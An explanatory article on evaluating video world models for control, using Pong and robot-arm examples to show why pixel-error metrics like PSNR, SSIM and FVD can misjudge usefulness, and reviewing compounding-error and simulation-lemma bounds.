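# Judging video world models by their usefulness for control

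## What is a video world model, and how are its predictions usually scored?

A video world model is a learned model that predicts the frames an agent will see next, given the frames it has already seen and the actions it takes. Researchers build such models for game-playing programs, robots and self-driving cars, largely so that an agent can predict the results of an action before taking it.

The Atari game Pong is a convenient small example. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth across a screen, and whoever misses it loses the round. According to *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a player scores +1 for winning a round and −1 for losing one, and the game ends when one side has won 21 rounds, so the total lies between −21 and 21. The ball is a quarter of the paddle's height, according to *Playing Atari Ball Games with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and the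 paddle takes time to move, so an agent that reacts only when the ball arrives will often be too late. The agent has to predict where the ball will be, which it can do because the ball keeps a fixed velocity while it flies.

The standard vocabulary fits this case easily. At each moment the agent receives an *observation*, here a frame of 210 by 160 colour pixels. One frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so agents often take the last four together. The agent responds with an *action*, one of six in Pong, and the rule by which it picks actions is its *policy*, or controller. The points are the *reward*. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, which in Pong means a whole game. Many methods discount later rewards, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, write the expected return of a policy π as

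$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, *H* is the number of steps and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. The Pong settings in *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for experiments of this kind, put γ at 0.99. A point won 100 steps from now then counts for about 0.37 of a point won at once.

A *dynamics model* is anything that predicts the next situation from the present one and an action. For Pong, it could be a few lines of arithmetic on the positions of the ball and paddles. A video world model is a dynamics model that works with images and has no built-in concept of a ball.

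### Predicting frames from actions

Ordinary video prediction takes a run of frames and continues it. For an agent that leaves out the part it controls, since the same four frames of Pong can lead to a higher paddle or a lower one depending on the joystick. *Action-conditional* video prediction adds the action to the input. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, defined the task as learning a function

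$$f: x_{1:t},\, a_t \rightarrow x_{t+1}$$

where $x_{1:t}$ are the frames so far, $a_t$ is the action and $x_{t+1}$ is the next frame. One of their two networks compresses the last four frames into a list of 2,048 numbers, transforms that list in a way that depends on the action, and expands the result back into a full colour frame. For each game they trained on about 500,000 frames, recorded while another program played.

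People use the broader term "world model" in different ways. Some world models predict a compressed internal state instead of images. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for models that predict how a robot's actions change the future, in a form that helps the robot make decisions. A model that only generates plausible video does not meet that definition.

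A single prediction does not reach far. In the Atari experiments of Oh and colleagues the agent chose an action 15 times a second, so one step covered a fifteenth of a second. To look further ahead, one feeds the model its own output:

1. Give the model real frames 1 to 4 and an action. It predicts frame 5.
2. Drop frame 1, add the predicted frame 5, and supply the next action. It predicts frame 6.
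3. Carry on in the same way. From the fifth prediction onwards the input contains no real frame at all.

A hundred of these steps cover just under seven seconds of play. Any mistake in frame 5 becomes part of the input for frame 6, so small errors can compound.

This is why it matters whether a loss covers one step or several. A *one-step loss* compares only the next predicted frame with the real one, and the model always starts from real frames. A multi-step loss unrolls the model for *K* steps and counts the error at each. For a single starting point *t*, the version that Oh and colleagues used is

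$$\mathcal{L}_K = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| \hat{x}_{t+k} - x_{t+k} \right\|^2$$

with $\hat{x}$ for predicted frames and $x$ for real ones; the full loss adds this up over all starting points in the data. Setting *K* to 1 gives the one-step loss. They trained with *K* at 1, then 3, then 5, and found that they needed this gradual lengthening to keep training stable.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

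In *open-loop evaluation*, the tester gives the model the opening frames and the actions from a recording, then compares the predicted frames with the recorded ones. Even in a hundred-step forecast, when the model may be working only from frames it predicted itself, the actions still come from the recording, not from an agent responding to the predictions.

In *closed-loop evaluation*, a policy chooses each action from the predicted frames, and the model then predicts the consequences of that action. If the predicted ball drifts too low, the policy sends the paddle too low, and the predicted game diverges further from the real one. Yu and colleagues observe that many world models look strong in open loop but degrade sharply in closed loop.

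*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes a closed-loop test of this kind. The researchers took five agents that learn with the help of their own world models, froze those models, and had a single policy trained in the real game play in each of them. They used an outside policy because each agent's own policy was trained jointly with its model and may have adapted to the model's faults. The generated games had errors in the ball's visibility, the ball's motion, and the picture's response to actions, and these errors recurred across models. The researchers judged the games by eye, so the examples show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

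### The usual scores

Most published scores for video prediction are open-loop. The oldest is the mean squared error (MSE). For a real frame *x* and a predicted frame *y*, each with *N* pixel values,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Every pixel has the same weight, whatever it depicts. Papers often convert the result into a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels:

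$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here *L* is the largest possible pixel value, which is 255 for ordinary 8-bit images. If every pixel in a predicted frame is off by 10 levels, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 decibels. Halving the MSE adds 3 decibels, so a higher PSNR is better. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, point out that PSNR is useful for comparing images with different ranges of pixel values but otherwise adds no information to the MSE. Below, "pixel error" refers to either measure.

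Perceptual metrics are designed to track human judgement instead. One is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004). SSIM compares two images patch by patch on average brightness, contrast, and the pattern that remains after adjusting for both. Identical images score 1. To show how SSIM differs from MSE, they distorted a photograph of a boat in several ways, adjusting each version to an MSE of 210. A version with a uniform shift in brightness, which looks nearly untouched, scored 0.99 on SSIM, while a heavily compressed version scored 0.69.

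LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images using a neural network instead of a hand-written formula. The network has been trained for some other visual task, typically recognising objects, and LPIPS measures how far apart its internal responses to the two images are. A lower score is better. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgements and weighted the responses to fit such judgements. In their main test, people saw an image patch with two distorted copies and said which copy was closer to the original. Squared pixel distance agreed with people 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%. Three object-recognition networks agreed 67.0% to 68.9% of the time before any fitting. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed a fair part of the gap between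 the two simpler measures and human agreement.

All of these scores are calculated frame by frame and then averaged over the video. The Fréchet video distance (FVD) instead compares a whole set of generated videos with a set of real ones. Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, run both sets through a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube clips, then compare the average and spread of its responses to each set. A low FVD means that the generated videos resemble the real ones as a group. A model can achieve this even if its individual predictions do not match what actually happened next, which is a considerable shortcoming for an agent that relies on those predictions.

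FVD predicted people's judgments of visual quality well in their tests. Among models with similar PSNR scores, it agreed with human raters in 81.0% of comparisons, although FVD differences of less than about 50 points meant little to the raters. It also changed when they shuffled or spliced frames, but how strongly it responds to such changes is disputed. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) reports that large corruptions of motion raise FVD only slightly, and that carefully selecting from generated videos without any motion can lower it drastically. The researchers attribute this to the action-recognition network, which seems to respond more to the content of frames than to motion. Networks trained on video without labels showed less of this bias.

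### Why these scores became standard

MSE and PSNR are popular largely because they are convenient. Wang and Bovik note that MSE has no parameters to set and takes one multiplication and two additions per pixel. It is also smooth, which makes it easy to train against. They add that people use MSE because everyone else does. Researchers have to compare new methods with old ones, and the old results were reported in MSE or PSNR.

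*A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (Oprea, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) notes that nobody has to label the data, because the next frame of any recording serves as the correct answer. The tester also doesn't need a task, a reward or a working robot. The review listed MSE, SSIM and PSNR as the most widely used measures in 2020, with some papers adding LPIPS or FVD.

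Robotics papers still report these five scores. Yu and colleagues tabulate 20 works, most of which use world models to train or improve policies. Eleven report at least one of the five scores for the predicted images, along with the success rate of the resulting policy.

### What agents do with a world model

Two standard ways of choosing actions appear in most of the experiments. The first is DQN (deep Q-network), introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It learns from screen images to estimate the discounted return from taking each available action and playing well afterwards. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but an agent that always did so might never discover anything better. DQN is therefore *epsilon-greedy*, meaning it picks a random action with a small probability ε. *Dopamine* lists ε as 0.1 during training and 0.05 during testing.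 Because DQN doesn't need a world model, it is useful for evaluating one independently.

The second is *model-predictive control*, which does need a model. The agent simulates many action sequences, scores the predicted outcomes, carries out only the start of the best sequence, and then plans again from what it observes. It can rarely try every sequence. Pong has six actions, which gives about 60 million sequences of just ten steps, so planners sample some and concentrate on the promising ones.

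World models have several uses, and each relies on the predictions in a different way:

- Planning: the agent compares the predicted results of candidate actions before it acts, as in model-predictive control.
- Training a policy: the agent practises inside the model and so needs less real experience. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, trained Atari players this way from 100,000 real interactions, about two hours of play.
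- Exploration: the agent uses predicted frames to pick actions that lead somewhere it has not recently been.
- Testing policies: developers run several finished policies in the model to find out which is best, and save themselves trials on real machines.
- Generating data: the model produces extra examples from which a separate policy learns.

None of the five image scores measures success at any of these. A developer with two Pong models would normally keep the one with the lower error on held-out recordings. That may well be the right choice, and Yu and colleagues accept that visual quality can go along with usefulness in some settings. But the ball takes up very little of the frame, even though the return depends almost entirely on it. The only way to find out whether a better frame score means better decisions is to have an agent use the models to make decisions.

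## How can a prediction with low pixel error be useless for control?

Pixel error is averaged over the whole frame, so a model can lose track of a small object such as a ball and still score well. It can also lower its error by blurring an object whose position it cannot predict, or by showing the usual motion regardless of what the agent does. An error too small to matter in one frame can also grow large thirty frames later.

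The examples below show by arithmetic how big these effects can be in a simplified Pong. Grey values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the background is black, and the ball is white, two pixels wide and four pixels high.

### Small objects

A frame of 210 by 160 has 33,600 pixels. Suppose a model predicts all of them correctly except that it leaves out the ball. Eight pixels are then wrong by 1, so

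$$\text{MSE} = \frac{8}{33{,}600} \approx 0.00024, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{0.00024} \approx 36.2 \text{ dB}$$

Another model puts the ball in the right place but makes the whole frame 0.02 too bright. That is about 5 levels out of 255, which a player would hardly notice. Its MSE is 0.02² = 0.0004, a PSNR of 34.0 decibels, so the frame without a ball gets the better score.

| Predicted frame | MSE | PSNR | Could an agent play from it? |
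|---|---|---|---|
| Ball missing | 0.00024 | 36.2 dB | No |
| Whole frame 0.02 too bright | 0.00040 | 34.0 dB | Yes |
| Ball three pixels too far left | 0.00048 | 33.2 dB | Usually |
| Ball on the wrong side of the court | 0.00048 | 33.2 dB | No |

The last two rows have the same error because pixel error doesn't measure distance. Once the predicted ball and the real one no longer overlap, 16 pixels are wrong (eight where the ball should be and eight where it shouldn't), and moving the predicted ball further away doesn't change the error. Leaving the ball out makes only eight pixels wrong, so a model that can't place the ball accurately gets a lower error by not drawing it.

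The same arithmetic applies when squared error is the training loss. The ball is 0.024% of the frame, so a network with limited capacity usually lowers its loss more by improving its prediction of the background than of the ball. *TaskSense* (2026) reports that control with models of this kind gets substantially worse when scenes are cluttered or the relevant objects take up little of the image.

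Small objects can also disappear before the model predicts anything. Many recent models first compress each frame into a short code, using a network called a tokenizer, and then predict codes instead of pixels. *IntPhys 2* (2025), a test of whether video models understand basic physics, reports that Cosmos, a large video model, failed to reconstruct a small ball after a few frames although the ball was still visible in the real input. The researchers suspect the tokenizer but call this speculative. They had also cut the frame rate drastically to fit the model's input, which may have hurt the model's performance.

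One remedy is to give the important pixels more weight in the loss. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) finds these pixels by covering parts of the image and checking whether the controller's action changes. It also adds a loss term that penalises differences between the controller's actions on the real and generated images. This method needs a finished controller, and the weights may not suit a different one. *StarWM* (2026) instead learns, without using reward, which regions an agent can control or predict, and reconstructs mainly those. Its default attention grid has only 8 by 8 cells, which can be too coarse for tiny objects. On a Pong frame, each cell would cover about 26 by 20 pixels, or 65 times the area of the ball.

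Weighting can help in testing too. *ACWM-Phys* (2026), a benchmark of physical interactions, reports a masked MSE beside the whole-frame figure.

### Averaging over possible futures

Now suppose the ball is about to appear in one of two places, A or B, and the model has no way of knowing which. Each pixel in A will be white half of the time and black half of the time. If the model predicts the value *p* there, its expected squared error is

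$$E(p) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2$$

The derivative, 2*p* − 1, is zero at *p* = ½, where the error is ¼. The same is true of the pixels in B. The best frame by this measure therefore shows two grey balls at half brightness, with a total expected error of 16 × ¼ = 4. A model that always draws one white ball at A has an error of 0 half of the time and 16 the other half, which averages 8. Leaving the ball out also gives an error of 8.

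The frame with two half-balls scores 3 decibels higher, but no such frame occurs in the game, so a policy trained on real frames has never had to respond to one.

The predicted ball gets fainter as the number of places it could be increases. If it could be in any of ten equally likely places, the frame with the lowest expected error shows ten balls, each at a tenth of full brightness. Its expected error is 7.2, compared with 8 for a blank court and 14.4 for a single sharp guess. A sharp guess among *n* equally likely places has an expected error of 16(1 − 1/*n*), which is higher than a blank court's error whenever *n* is above two.

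The argument also applies to games with little randomness, such as Pong. If a model estimates the ball's speed only roughly, the ball's position a few steps ahead is uncertain, and the same choice arises.

Oprea and colleagues describe this as regression to the mean, and in 2020 they still considered it an open problem. Switching to absolute error replaces the mean of the possible values with their median, which may be no better for a ball. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of three places, each pixel is black in at least two of the three cases, so the median frame is empty. They list several other remedies, including extra loss terms for sharp edges, perceptual losses, and adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell generated frames from real ones. Probabilistic models address the cause more directly because they can generate several different futures instead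 of one compromise.

### Ignored actions

A model can also score well without using the action. Take a Pong paddle 4 pixels wide and 16 high, and suppose that each step moves it four pixels up or down. The recordings come from a good player who, in some situation, moves up nine times out of ten. A model that disregards the joystick and always moves the paddle up will be exactly right in nine cases. In the tenth the paddle is eight pixels too high and 64 pixels are wrong. The average MSE is

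$$0.1 \times \frac{64}{33{,}600} \approx 0.00019$$

or 37.2 decibels, better than anything in the table above. But an agent that uses this model to choose between up and down will get the same video for both.

Oh and colleagues trained an action-blind network as a baseline in 2015. *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (2025) later compared models with and without access to the action on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a cube. It measured how much each model's PSNR dropped when the true action was replaced with ten random ones. For the model with access to actions, the drop grew from 4.75 decibels with 100 training demonstrations to 6.29 with 500. For the action-blind model it was about zero throughout, since that model never received the action. Yet with 500 demonstrations the action-blind model had the higher PSNR under the true action, because it had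 learned how such videos usually continue.

The researchers also compared their own model, trained on both random and expert movements, with an existing model, UVA, on recordings from a real robot arm. UVA was slightly better on expert trajectories, at 25.70 decibels against 24.91, but much worse on random ones, at 19.10 against 22.84. Someone who tested only on expert recordings would have chosen UVA and discovered its weakness only when an agent tried something new.

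*AnyGoal* (2026) links the problem to the training data. An expert's actions are largely predictable from the situation, so a model can learn what usually happens next without learning what the action does. In the environments it covers, the more biased the expert's behaviour was, the less the model's predictions responded to changes in the action. This is a correlation, and *AnyGoal* notes that a weak response isn't necessarily wrong.

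Tests that swap actions need some care because different actions can produce identical images. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) shuffled the commands in a particle simulation and rendered the true results. After one step, the particles had moved, but the median shift was less than a thousandth of a pixel, so 41.5% of the image pairs were identical and no model could have told them apart. After three steps, 32.5% were still identical.

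### Compounding error

The examples so far concern single frames. How fast can the error grow once a model runs on its own predictions?

Let *s* be the state of the game, for instance the position and velocity of the ball. The real game follows $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$ and the model follows $\hat{s}_{t+1} = \hat{f}(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$, starting from the same state and taking the same actions. Two assumptions are enough:

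- From any real state, one step of the model is off by at most ε.
- If two inputs differ by some distance, the model's outputs differ by at most *L* times that distance. The number *L* is a *Lipschitz constant* of the model.

Write $e_t$ for the distance between the predicted and real states after *t* steps. Adding and subtracting $\hat{f}(s_t, a_t)$ splits the next error into two parts:

$$e_{t+1} \le \|\hat{f}(\hat{s}_t,a_t) - \hat{f}(s_t,a_t)\| + \|\hat{f}(s_t,a_t) - f(s_t,a_t)\| \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon$$

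The old error grows by a factor of at most *L*, and the new step adds at most ε. Since $e_0 = 0$, repeating this *H* times gives

$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply *H*ε if *L* is exactly 1.

A one-step error of 0.1 pixels is too small to see, but it can grow over a forecast of 30 steps, which is two seconds of play at 15 steps a second. The bound on the error after 30 steps is 3 pixels if *L* = 1, and 16.4 pixels, about the height of the paddle, if *L* = 1.1. If *L* = 0.9, the error can never exceed 1 pixel, however long the forecast. A one-step loss measures something like ε, not *L*, so all three models can have the same loss.

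This bound describes the worst case, and it soon becomes meaningless. At 100 steps with *L* = 1.1, it allows an error of almost 14,000 pixels on a screen 210 pixels high. Real errors often cancel or die out, but some moments in a game amplify them. For example, a one-pixel difference in the ball's position can determine whether it bounces off the edge of the paddle or continues past it. The first assumption is also hard to verify, because the bound depends on the largest one-step error, while a test usually reports the average over recorded states. An agent may well reach states that the recordings don't include.

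### Training a model on its own predictions

The natural response is to train the model the way an agent will use it. *Recurrent Environment Simulators* (Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) studied how much this helps. It built on the networks of Oh and colleagues and used ten Atari games, with five million training frames and one million test frames per game. A trained DQN agent played the games, choosing a random action a fifth of the time.

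Their network carries a memory from one step to the next. In the main comparison it first took in ten real frames and then predicted the following 15, and the loss covered those 15. At each of these steps the network could receive either the real previous frame or its own prediction of it. The researchers compared eight schemes for choosing between the two during training, including:

- real frames at every step;
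- real frames for the first ten steps, then predictions for five;
- real frames for the first five steps, then predictions for ten;
- real frames and predictions in alternation;
- predictions at every step.

Each model then predicted up to 100 steps ahead on test recordings. Models trained with more consecutive predicted inputs generally had lower error at long range, and those trained only on predicted inputs always had the lowest. Alternating real and predicted inputs was less effective than using the same number of predicted inputs in a row. With alternation, the network never has to predict more than two steps ahead before it receives a real frame.

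Training the network to stay consistent over 15 steps made its short-term predictions less accurate, mostly by blurring them. Chiappa and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, more of which goes to modeling how objects move and less to their exact appearance. The network lost different details in different games.

| Game | Trained on real frames only | Trained on predictions only |
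|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ball often leaves a paddle in the wrong direction, and rarely disappears | Direction much more accurate, but the ball disappears more often and is less sharp |
| Seaquest | Fish vanish after a few steps and no new ones arrive | New fish arrive, more often in the right place, but blurred |
| Breakout | Ball drawn more often but misplaced, and it often disappears after hitting the paddle | Paddle very accurate, ball almost always missing |

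In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, so a prediction without the ball is useless for playing. Yet at long range, the model trained only on predictions had an error as low as any of the others, and in the detailed analysis its error was the lowest. Chiappa and colleagues give the same explanation as the arithmetic above, that a frame with no ball is closer to the real frame than one with the ball in the wrong place. They called the error a misleading guide to the desired performance.

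The same training scheme had trouble with the bullets in Space Invaders, which Oh and colleagues had also found missing from their predictions. In Breakout, results improved greatly with DQN's preprocessing, which makes the ball larger. This supports the idea that the ball's size was the problem.

Lengthening the training sequences from 15 to 30 steps improved long-range accuracy, but with 75 steps, some predictions of the game Fishing Derby faded, and in Pong the ball and the opponent's paddle could suddenly start moving in a different pattern.

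#### The human-play test

All of these errors were measured on recordings of the DQN agent. Chiappa and colleagues also had people play Breakout, Pong and Freeway inside the models, choosing their own actions and seeing only predicted frames. The models worked well in some games. One person played 500 steps of Pong with accurate scoring and motion, and another played 350 steps of Breakout.

Models trained only on predicted frames were generally more fragile when a player reached situations missing from the training data. People could play for longer in models trained on a mixture of real and predicted frames, even though those models had higher long-range test error. Chiappa and colleagues suggest that the models with the best long-range scores were more at risk of fitting the DQN agent's habits. They also noticed models predicting an event because a certain sequence of actions had always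 accompanied it in the recordings, not because its real cause was present.

This test was informal, with no reported counts of players or games, so we can't tell from it how large the difference was. But it shows that the ranking by long-range error can reverse when someone else chooses the actions.

### Do newer losses and models remove these faults?

Many current video world models use diffusion or a closely related method called flow matching. Both methods start from random noise and turn it into a frame over several steps, so different noise can lead to different futures.

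This largely solves the problem of averaging. Such networks still train on a squared error, and their first guess, made when the input is almost pure noise, is a kind of average. *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies* shows early estimates that are coherent but blurry, and later steps settle on one version. In the two-place example, a perfect model of this type would draw one sharp ball, at A or B with equal chance. Its expected error would be 8, compared with 4 for the frame with two grey balls, so its PSNR would be 3 decibels lower.

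Sharper detail can improve control. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) argued that compressing frames into discrete codes may discard details that matter to an agent, and trained Atari agents inside a diffusion model instead. Their mean score of 1.46, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, was the best at the time for agents trained entirely inside a world model.

Perceptual losses don't fully solve this problem. They can favour sharp, natural-looking objects, but they still compare one predicted image with one real image, and that comparison doesn't depend on what a different action would have done. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a tokenizer on squared error plus LPIPS, using 200 simulated tasks. It reconstructed those tasks at 38.3 decibels but ten new ones at only 17.3. Given an unfamiliar maze,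 it could draw the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a different maze. The loss was probably not the cause, since a tokenizer that others had trained on far more data reached 36.6 decibels on the new tasks.

A multi-step loss directly addresses compounding errors. It should also increase the penalty for ignoring actions, because a paddle that moves the wrong way for ten steps ends up further from its correct position than after one step. But it doesn't help when leaving an object out gives a lower loss than drawing it in the wrong place, and the Breakout example suggests that it can make this problem worse.

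Errors still compound in recent models, though sometimes slowly. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) tested five robot world models, two of them also in a modified version, on single predictions and on longer chains. All seven did worse on the chains by PSNR, LPIPS and FVD. PSNR fell by between 0.35 and 1.4 decibels, far from the explosive growth in error that the bound permits. However, averages can hide sudden failures. Hansen and Wang describe a Pong ball that teleports back into play after a point. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works, reports that in almost all generative world models, objects appear or vanish without cause, shapes drift, and the effects of actions vary from one moment to the next.

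The best-documented problem in current models is that they fail to follow the actions they are given. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, trained six models on expert demonstrations from a robot simulator. They then gave the models both expert actions and unfamiliar ones, such as slightly altered expert actions or random feasible ones, and ran the same actions in the simulator to get the true result. In all six models, the predicted path of the robot's gripper was 10 to 35 millimetres further from the true path for unfamiliar actions than for expert ones. Their method for reading positions from video is accurate to about 3 millimetres, so the difference is real. Some videos became visibly distorted, while others looked plausible but showed the wrong movement.

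A model can also predict the wrong movement by showing an action succeed when it should fail. A simulator that does this misleads anyone who trains or evaluates a policy in it, so a benchmark called MiraBench, described in the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), tests for this error. *World-in-World* (2025) shows that some navigation models go wrong on even simpler commands, drifting or inventing scenery when the only command is to go forward.

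Modern models do use actions. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), substituting the actions from another clip raised pixel error by 62% to 102% on familiar data and by 20% to 26% on unfamiliar data. The smaller rise on unfamiliar data may mean that the models use actions less well there, or only that their error was higher to begin with.

A more direct remedy is to train the model on the effect of the action. *Learning What Actions Change* adds known random disturbances to a robot's movements during recording, then uses an extra loss to compare how strongly the real and generated videos vary with them. If some feature of the image changes by $\beta$ per unit of disturbance in the real video and by $\hat{\beta}$ in the generated one, the loss is proportional to $(\beta - \hat{\beta})^2$. A model that ignores the action has $\hat{\beta} = 0$, so its loss is proportional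 to $\beta^2$ even if its frames look good.

In one test, robot policies were run inside each model, and their success rates there were correlated with those on the real robot. On one robot arm, adding an extra training loss to a model called DreamDojo raised this correlation from 0.47 to 0.79, while PSNR rose by only half a decibel. On a two-armed robot, the model with the lowest (best) FVD had a correlation of 0.33, while another model with a noticeably worse FVD and almost the same PSNR had a correlation of 0.69. The correlations come from a few versions of each policy on two tasks, with 12 episodes each, so small differences between them mean little.

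*What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) found a similar mismatch when researchers tried to recover the robot's action from each model's internal codes. An action-conditioned diffusion model and several reconstruction networks had the highest PSNR, but predicting actions from their codes was no more accurate than always guessing the average action. Codes from V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict abstract features instead of pixels, explained 40% of the variation in the actions, and 84% after further training on this task. The models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of predicting pixels.

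Pixel error still carries some information about usefulness. When Hansen and Wang adapted their model to the ten new tasks with different sets of recordings, the versions that predicted video better mostly planned better too. Adaptation on randomly chosen actions was an exception. The unadapted model predicted video 12.5 decibels worse than repeating the last frame and scored 0.276 on a planning scale from 0 to 1. After this adaptation, it beat the repeated frame by 2.7 decibels but scored 0.228. With three episodes per task, that gap in scores may be noise, but the 15-decibel improvement in prediction evidently did not improve control.

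The choice of recordings seems to matter as much as the choice of score. Chen and colleagues calculated PSNR on the same mixture of expert and unfamiliar actions as their gripper test, always comparing the prediction with the action's true result. PSNR then ranked the six expert-trained models in almost the same order as the gripper error did, with only two neighbours swapped. A model that ignores the action scores poorly on such recordings, because the usual motion is often the wrong one. Adding unfamiliar actions to the training data also helped. For Motus, one of the six models, it nearly halved the researchers' combined error for wrong movement and visual failure, and raised PSNR by 2 decibels.

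## When does accurate prediction guarantee good control?

A model that predicts accurately enough in every situation, whatever the agent does, will support good decisions. The *simulation lemma* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) quantifies how accurate the model must be, and the required accuracy is very high.

### The simulation lemma

The lemma compares a real environment with a model of it, under two assumptions:

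- Both have the same states, actions, discount factor γ (below 1) and rewards, and every reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$.
- For every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within *e* of the real one in *total variation*, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event.

If *e* is 0.01 and the ball really has a 60% chance of hitting the paddle on the next step, the model's estimate of that chance must be between 59% and 61%.

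The *value* of a state under a policy π is the expected return from that state onwards. Let $V$ be the value in the real environment and $\hat{V}$ the value in the model. Then for any policy and any state *s*,

$$|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\, e\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof is short. A state's value is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

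$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[V]\right) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[V - \hat{V}]$$

where $P$ is the real distribution of next states and $\hat{P}$ the model's. In the first bracket, the same function is averaged over two distributions. No value exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so misplacing a fraction *e* of the probability changes the average by at most $e R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The last term is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest value error in any state. So

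$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\, e\, R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta$$

and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

With γ = 0.99, as in the Pong settings above, and *e* = 0.01, the bound is 99 $R_{\max}$, but no policy can be worth more than 100 $R_{\max}$. A policy that looks perfect in the model might be worth almost nothing in reality, so this kind of guarantee is close to useless.

Part of the problem is the proof. It lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step without limit, as if it could eventually misplace more than all of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead keep track of how much the two distributions still overlap, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after *t* steps. Their bound is

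$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}\right)$$

| Transition error *e* | Classic bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

(All in units of $R_{\max}$, with γ = 0.99 and a maximum value of 100.)

Nobody can improve on the right-hand column without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. In the real environment, a state gives a reward of $R_{\max}$ at every step forever. In the model, each step also has a 1% chance of leading to a state that never gives any reward. The real value is 100 and the model's is 50.3, so a 1% error per step can roughly halve the value.

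The guarantee is even weaker for an agent that uses the model to choose its policy, because the policy that is best in the model can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the value error. At *e* = 0.01, this limit is 99.5 even with the better bound. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 10, *e* would have to be about 0.0005 in every state and for every action.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and *e* = 0.01, the classic bound is 0.9 against a maximum of 10, which is useful. But a discount of 0.9 makes a reward 50 steps away nearly worthless, and a rally in Pong can easily last that long.

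Total variation also penalizes small errors in video heavily. If a game has only one possible next frame and the model predicts a single frame that differs from it by one grey level in one pixel, the total variation is 1, the maximum. The Lipschitz argument in the previous section penalizes small errors less, but it also requires a limit on the error in every state.

### Average accuracy on recorded data

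A test on recordings usually gives only a model's average error. Is that enough?

There is a version of the lemma for this case, which Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take from earlier work. For a policy π with real expected return $J$ and predicted return $\hat{J}$,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_M} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right)$$

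Here $\epsilon_M$ is an upper bound on the model's average error on the recorded data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is an upper bound on how much π differs in any state from the policy that collected the data. Both quantities are measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is about 14,000 $R_{\max}$. If the model is perfect on the recordings ($\epsilon_M = 0$) and the new policy differs from the old one by only 0.0001, the bound is still 280 $R_{\max}$, nearly three times the largest possible return. Keeping the new policy close to the old one also conflicts with the usual goal of improving on it quickly, as Wei and colleagues point out.

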